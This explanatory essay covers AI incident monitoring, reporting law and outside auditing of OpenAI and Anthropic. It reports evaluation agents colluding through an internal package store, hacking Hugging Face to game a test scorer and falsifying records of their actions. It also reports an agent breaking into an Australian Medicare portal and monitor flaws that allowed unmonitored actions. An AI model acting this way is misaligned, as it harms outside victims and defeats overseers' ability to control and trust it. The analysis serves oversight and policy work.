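When a developer uses its own models internally, the concern is what they do without being asked. The developer can read everything in this setting, including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Before July, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly when staff used models for coding. It paid less attention to research workloads such as training runs and evaluations, and the Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation.

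Under the system OpenAI described in August, an incident should go through these steps:

1. Software records the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the sequence of its actions.
2. A monitor searches the record for signs of trouble, such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round a safeguard.
3. If it finds any, it notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
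4. The people paged can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause it.

OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page. It says its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack, and the next incident may look different. The fourth step is probably the most valuable change, because staff must now pause the work when they are unsure.

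### Why nobody can read everything

Monitoring costs money for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the monitor reads, and an agent on a hard task can write for days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although some of that went on experiments. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were "often-unreliable". OpenAI's search of its past runs covered billions. At $300 each, reviewing one billion runs would cost $300 billion, so a developer has to start with cheaper screening, which makes more mistakes.

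Those mistakes use up staff time. Let *r* be the share of runs with real misconduct, *s* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of innocent runs that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

Suppose a developer has a million agent runs a day, and in 10 of them the agent does something seriously wrong. The monitor catches 90% of those and flags only 0.1% of the innocent runs. Staff would get 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be real. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full days. Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce that to about seven people, but a monitor that flags fewer innocent runs usually misses more real cases. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real.

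Monitoring also depends on understanding what the model writes. METR marked some passages of reasoning that it wasn't sure it understood, and many of the agents' messages to each other were long strings of capitals and task codes. If models come to reason in private shorthand, or without text at all, monitors will have to rely on their actions alone, and will often see those too late to prevent anything.

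### What counts as a reportable incident

According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The EU Code has a longer list, and its deadlines depend on the kind of incident.

| | What developers must report | Deadline |
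|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage); a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
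| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

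SB 53's deception category excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A report to California need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year.

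Developers can report only basic facts by a short deadline. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months. The EU Code deals with this by requiring updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 allows developers to amend their first report but doesn't require them to.

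All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report, or keeps it from arising if the developer never notices the incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it, usually because their tasks were impossible.

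| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of disallowed internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious scanning. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that someone has taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They take it offline. Cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. |
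| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI matches credentials its agents had collected to the breach and informs Hugging Face. |
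| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role. |

OpenAI received many alerts before the attack. Its staff investigated them and fixed some of the faults, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize that the agents were working together. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these alerts could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, as KQED reported, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

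California decided that SB 53 didn't apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena had been less sure in July. They thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries. After the hearing, METR reported that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. This does less to settle whether the attack materially increased catastrophic risk, so the state's reading is still defensible. New York's law, which wasn't yet in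 force, would have raised the same difficulty.

The EU Code fits the facts better because, on any ordinary reading, agents that take over parts of another company's production systems have committed a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code may not cover the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. If the Code applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report to the AI Office.

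### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its past training and evaluation runs for other misconduct. It found that an internal agent, asked to research medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got the server to run its commands without logging in. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

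Documents released by the Australian parliament, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. |
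| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability. |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach. |

OpenAI notified the government 83 days after the break-in. Nearly two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, and better monitoring could have shortened that part. OpenAI then knew about the break-in for 29 days before telling the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government was also slow. Its own systems had missed the break-in, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office after OpenAI's email. AI companies that find such a breach need a better contact than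 a public tip line.

The incident almost certainly fell outside SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the agent bypassed a foreign government's controls rather than deceiving its developer. It probably wasn't serious enough for the EU Code either, since it exposed only aggregate statistics and technical files. If the state deadlines had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed California's by two weeks and New York's by nearly four.

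OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the attacker, while nobody in Australia knew there had been a break-in. OpenAI may also have needed time to sort through the results of an enormous search. But a similar case emerged in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local described the hijacking as previously undisclosed.

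### Why monitoring is likely to spread faster than reporting

Monitoring helps the company that pays for it. It keeps criminals off the product and stops a customer's agent from deleting the wrong files. Monitoring internal agents also protects the developer's own systems, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its systems in July. Software does most of the monitoring, so a developer that has built a monitor for one model can adapt it for the next. Internal monitoring inconveniences researchers, which may explain why OpenAI was slower to apply it to research than to coding. An attack on another company has made that inconvenience much easier to justify.

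Reporting mostly helps other people, while the drawbacks fall on the developer. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information can face more scrutiny than those that say little. While drafting its report, METR kept in mind that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators next time, though it stands by its conclusions.

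Developers report promptly when there is an established way to do it and they face little blame. On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had compromised Artifactory, OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security researchers have exchanged such reports for decades, and the flaw was in JFrog's code. Developers have no comparable routine for reporting that their own agents have misbehaved, and doing so is much less comfortable.

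A wider legal definition would help. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event reveals something new about risk, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard, even if nobody is harmed. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But a wider definition also gives developers more reason to avoid detecting such events, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

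### Would aviation's system work for AI?

Aviation dealt with a similar reluctance by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so people don't have to report to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and operators must immediately notify a separate investigator of accidents.

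The near-miss half of this system would clearly be useful in AI. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents in a sealed test were communicating and probing the network, though as far as anyone knew, the agents had harmed no outsiders. A neutral body that received such reports could have warned other developers, several of which were running cyber tests with misconfigured internet access that summer. SB 53 already keeps reports confidential, but it offers no relief from penalties, and its definition of a reportable incident excludes most near misses.

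Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights take off every hour, but only a handful of companies could have run a test with a thousand agents, so readers could often guess the source. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals from a regulator's penalty. An AI company has more to fear from victims' lawsuits and anxious investors, and a waiver from California's attorney general wouldn't protect it from either.

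The system would probably transfer better to AI if it protected employees. An engineer who thinks colleagues have dismissed a serious alert could file a report without accusing the company of breaking the law. The reports would still be useful if readers guessed which company they came from. Developers would need to promise not to punish employees for such reports, even when the reports reveal technical details. Confidential reporting would work poorly once an agent has entered someone else's system, because the owner needs to know quickly to change passwords and fix the vulnerability. In those cases, a short compulsory notice to the victim, modeled on aviation's accident rule, would do more good than immunity.

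## How much can outside auditors see, and what may they publish?

An incident report contains only what the developer noticed and chose to disclose. An outside auditor can look for what the developer missed or withheld, if the developer opens its records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the access that its own risk staff have, and OpenAI agreed to narrower assessments by four organisations. Auditors now see far more than they did in 2025, but they can't publish much of it, so readers have to take part of each conclusion on trust.

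### Testing a model and auditing a company

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments in areas including autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

Such tests show what a model can do, but not whether staff kept the monitoring switched on or whether a stronger model is already in use inside the company. An auditor needs access to the company's code, records and staff to find that out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore give the auditor two jobs: verifying the developer's safety and security claims, and judging its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have the audit cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI, and they warn against judging a whole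 company by one component. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still be misused if a thief copies its weights and trains the refusals away.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as a whole and designed the assessment to run periodically, regardless of model releases. But METR could disclose a developer's non-public information only with that developer's approval.

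### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who reads a company's summary of its safety work and one who searches the company's servers could both issue a clean report, and readers would struggle to tell how much each report was worth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

At AAL-1, the highest level reached in practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should begin at AAL-1, and that those closest to the state of the art should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

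An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less, and an AAL-4 auditor can rule out any important deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so the paper recommends research and early pilots, starting with AAL-3. At AAL-4, for example, the auditor would need an independent way to account for what the company's chips had been doing, because the company could hide a training run by leaving it out of the records.

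Auditors also need more time as the level rises, because checking a claim takes longer than accepting it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a thorough audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated checks in between. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

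### METR inside Anthropic

In the week before Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's terms were more generous, at least for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

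Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

Only METR has this arrangement. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
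- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- METR's top tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

Biological weapons are among the gravest risks in Anthropic's framework, but SecureBio, the outside reviewer, still needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

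Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners are there by law. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

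### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its general approach on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the document's two main terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine both, and asked for time to fix problems before publication.

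On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the four assignments differ greatly.

Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

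METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can sample saved versions of the model and records of the model's actions. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to see how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

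Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right, since an audit is mainly for people outside the company.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI agreements known in most detail, Apollo's and Transluce's. Some of Apollo's terms come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and most of Transluce's come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

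| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems. OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected evaluations; many past transcripts |
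| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
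| Disputes | METR may publicly question redactions | Apollo may publicly explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI executives and a board committee, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle a company's secrets, though it also lets OpenAI reject someone it finds inconvenient.

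The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found an equally serious problem in such a model, it could report the finding in full to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but couldn't publish it. Outsiders also can't test internal models themselves, so an embedded assessor has the most to add there.

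Developers have reason to be careful about access. They worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Hackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Both developers have assessors work on company devices in the company's offices, which reduces that danger without limiting what the assessors see.

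### What employees may tell an auditor

Staff can tell an auditor things the company may not have written down, such as which documents are out of date, which alarms everyone ignores and what nobody has checked. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's announcement a day later came fairly close to that, but OpenAI's terms are much more restrictive.

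Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes that colleagues turned off a monitor for a week during training. If the engineer isn't on the approved list and contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with the engineer, who may well prefer to say nothing as a result.

An approved engineer can speak to Apollo, but before publishing what the engineer says, Apollo must either confirm it independently, for example from the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

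Attestation has some value because it stops an assessor from publishing rumors as findings and puts the company on record, so a false attestation would be much harder to excuse later than a casual remark. Readers also learn a little from a refusal to attest, but OpenAI might refuse whether the engineer was right or wrong. The approval rule is harder to defend, because an auditor could require evidence for everything an employee says without the company knowing who said it.

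### Altman's pledge and the dismissed employees

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. In November, several researchers objected that OpenAI had delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

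OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad said that OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

The critics have the stronger case. Altman's promise set the standard at what an employee can see, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. The programme may still satisfy OpenAI's other promise, the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the Accord but not Altman's pledge.

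He also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access. Carrying out that plan would be good evidence that the November terms were a first step, while keeping the same restrictions would make them look like a retreat.

OpenAI had already raised doubts about its promise of embedded evaluators in October, when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The three said afterwards that they worried the company was walking back the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he described Altman's pledge as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

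Boise State Public Radio reports no reason from OpenAI for the dismissals, and no claim by the three that they were fired for their views on auditing. The timing alone can't establish that they were. Whatever the reason, outside evaluators lost an experienced contact inside the company, and employees may have become more cautious about speaking frankly to assessors.

### What auditors have published so far

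Auditors have published several reports from inside the two companies, but none yet under OpenAI's November agreements. Transluce's staff don't start work until December, and Apollo's four-month period runs into 2027.

Outside auditors got their first substantial look inside OpenAI in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

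OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. Reuters reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. OpenAI's November terms are a clear improvement on this point because they let both Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

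METR's reviews of Anthropic show how redaction changes as the auditor sees more. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on all five redactions. It thought that publishing the hidden passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected some of the redaction labels. For example, one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Comments like these let outsiders judge the redactions with the help of someone who has read the hidden text.

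By November this was much harder. METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, and some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing their contents. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's stated reason was to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers. That worry is legitimate, and better drafting won't remove it, because the records that show how quickly a company is improving its models also show competitors how to do it. Even if every auditor gets excellent access, redactions will probably be heaviest in reports on automated AI research and lighter in reports on whether the company followed its own procedures.

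The November terms also let Anthropic redact any non-public information in the report, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier, in October, provided for narrowly defined redactions. METR may have agreed the terms of this assessment separately, but the next few reports should show which rule applies in practice.

When a report is heavily redacted, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement and its willingness to publish findings its host won't like. METR has some record of doing so. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic for drawing on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR published this before it had employee-like access, and Anthropic still invited it in. This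 is better evidence of independence than any contract clause, but one case can't show what would happen if a bad finding threatened a major release.

### Placing the arrangements on the scale

METR's position at Anthropic fits AAL-2 best. It sees a wide range of non-public material, speaks to staff and can report on the company's practices as well as its models. But in November much of its evidence still consisted of Anthropic's own surveys, benchmark scores and usage figures. The case for AAL-2 would be firmer if reports showed that METR drew its own samples from raw records, checked what staff told it, and listed any requests that Anthropic refused. AAL-2 also calls for a broad view of the company's risks, but Anthropic's reviewer for biological weapons is still in the lowest tier.

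Transluce's pilot belongs at AAL-1 because it lasts six weeks, covers one kind of evaluation, and leaves OpenAI to decide whether to grant any further access. METR's work at OpenAI is harder to classify. METR can search the records of a training run itself, so it relies less on OpenAI's statements, but the assessment covers only one run. AAL-1 is the safer label until METR has examined more of the company. Goodfire's work hardly belongs on the scale, given its audience.

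Apollo comes closest to AAL-2 among OpenAI's assessors, because its four claims cover training, testing and internal use. Much depends on how it tests the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose 10 in every million transcripts contain an attempt. A random sample of 10,000 would include none of them about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, Apollo would need to sample about 300,000. METR spent about $300 per transcript on the Hugging Face records, and at that rate the review would cost about $90 million.

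Apollo will therefore have to start from behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, so its answer will be only as reliable as those monitors. It could strengthen the result by planting known examples of subversion and measuring how many the monitors catch. If it also chose which records to search and reported every refusal, AAL-2 would be a fair description of the parts of OpenAI it covers.

Together, the four assessments still omit much of what Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should examine. None of the announced assignments covers the theft of model weights or how OpenAI's executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Neither company's arrangement comes near AAL-3, because an assessor can't prove that the records it is shown are complete.

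## Who pays the auditors, and are there enough of them?

Even full access to a developer's records is of little use without skilled people to read them. Only a few small organisations do this work for frontier models, and the best known of them now has more trouble finding staff than money. Donors fund some of the work, and the assessed companies pay for some. A field experiment on factory pollution in India provides the best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest.

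### A small field with new money

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The increase may be smaller than it looks, because donors sometimes spread a commitment over several years. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, would give about $38 million to RAND and METR for joint work on evaluations.

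METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its funders include Britain's AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

Other nonprofits work with much smaller sums. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. It reports that FAR.AI had earlier found Google's Gemini manipulating users into endorsing mass violence, though the model refused when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the behaviour sharply. Founders Pledge was justifying its own grant, but the example suggests a small team can find a serious fault.

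For-profit companies are growing too. Vals AI, which builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture, one of the big consulting firms, is supplying Anthropic with embedded evaluators from its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for them directly.

Government institutes add some capacity, but AISI and its American counterpart depend on developers' consent. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but Founders Pledge judged that it lacked the capacity to enforce the AI Act's safety standards.

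METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, and its website lists about two dozen technical staff. If the six employees with access to Anthropic's systems are all technical, Anthropic alone takes up about a quarter of that staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said the problem is talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays a Business Insider report. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At the top salary, $71 million would pay one person for about 140 years if none of it went to computing.

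AI companies compete with auditors for the same people. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for the labs, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times the median American professor's salary in those fields. Some move to see the technology up close, which may matter more than the pay. Embedded evaluation could help auditors recruit because it offers some of that access without a job at the lab.

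### How many audits the law could require

Demand for compulsory audits depends largely on Congress. California's SB 53 doesn't require them. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would start in 2028 at the earliest, if Congress passed the bill in 2027.

For a rough estimate of how many auditors are needed, suppose that ten developers each needed a yearly audit. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years, so ten audits of that size would occupy 20 people full-time. If each developer instead had six auditors all year, as Anthropic has from METR, the total would be 60. The largest developers would also need licensed verifiers. Testing before release, which the EU Code requires by default, would add about 11 full-time people if four testers spent 20 business days on each of 30 models a year, a total of 2,400 working days.

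So the whole system might need only about a hundred specialists, which is tiny by the standards of accountancy but several times METR's technical staff. The work also comes in bursts. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. An evaluator with just enough staff for an average month would have too few in a month with three big launches.

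Even with enough staff, some tests would be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for them. For a test with 20 flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million.

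Reviews of company documents are already slow. METR published its comments on two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The delay may partly reflect negotiations over redactions, but a review that slow couldn't inform a release decision in August. A shortage of auditors could also let more developers use the EU Code's exemption for those that can't find a qualified evaluator.

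### When the client chooses and pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

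Enron was an extreme case, but the same pressure can sway an audit without leading to fraud. Assessors may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job at one they now assess. A large consulting firm may have other business with the developer, as Andersen had with Enron. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the worry with CNBC by asking what follows an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

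Refusing the company's money removes only part of this pressure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He blamed that dependence for the short testing periods and limited access. Donors have preferences too, and those who worry about losing control of AI will tend to fund auditors who look for that danger and may leave more ordinary harms to other funders.

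A developer also has power over the staff who help an auditor. CNBC reports that two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The channel would need to cover employees too, since they have more to lose than the assessors do.

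### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

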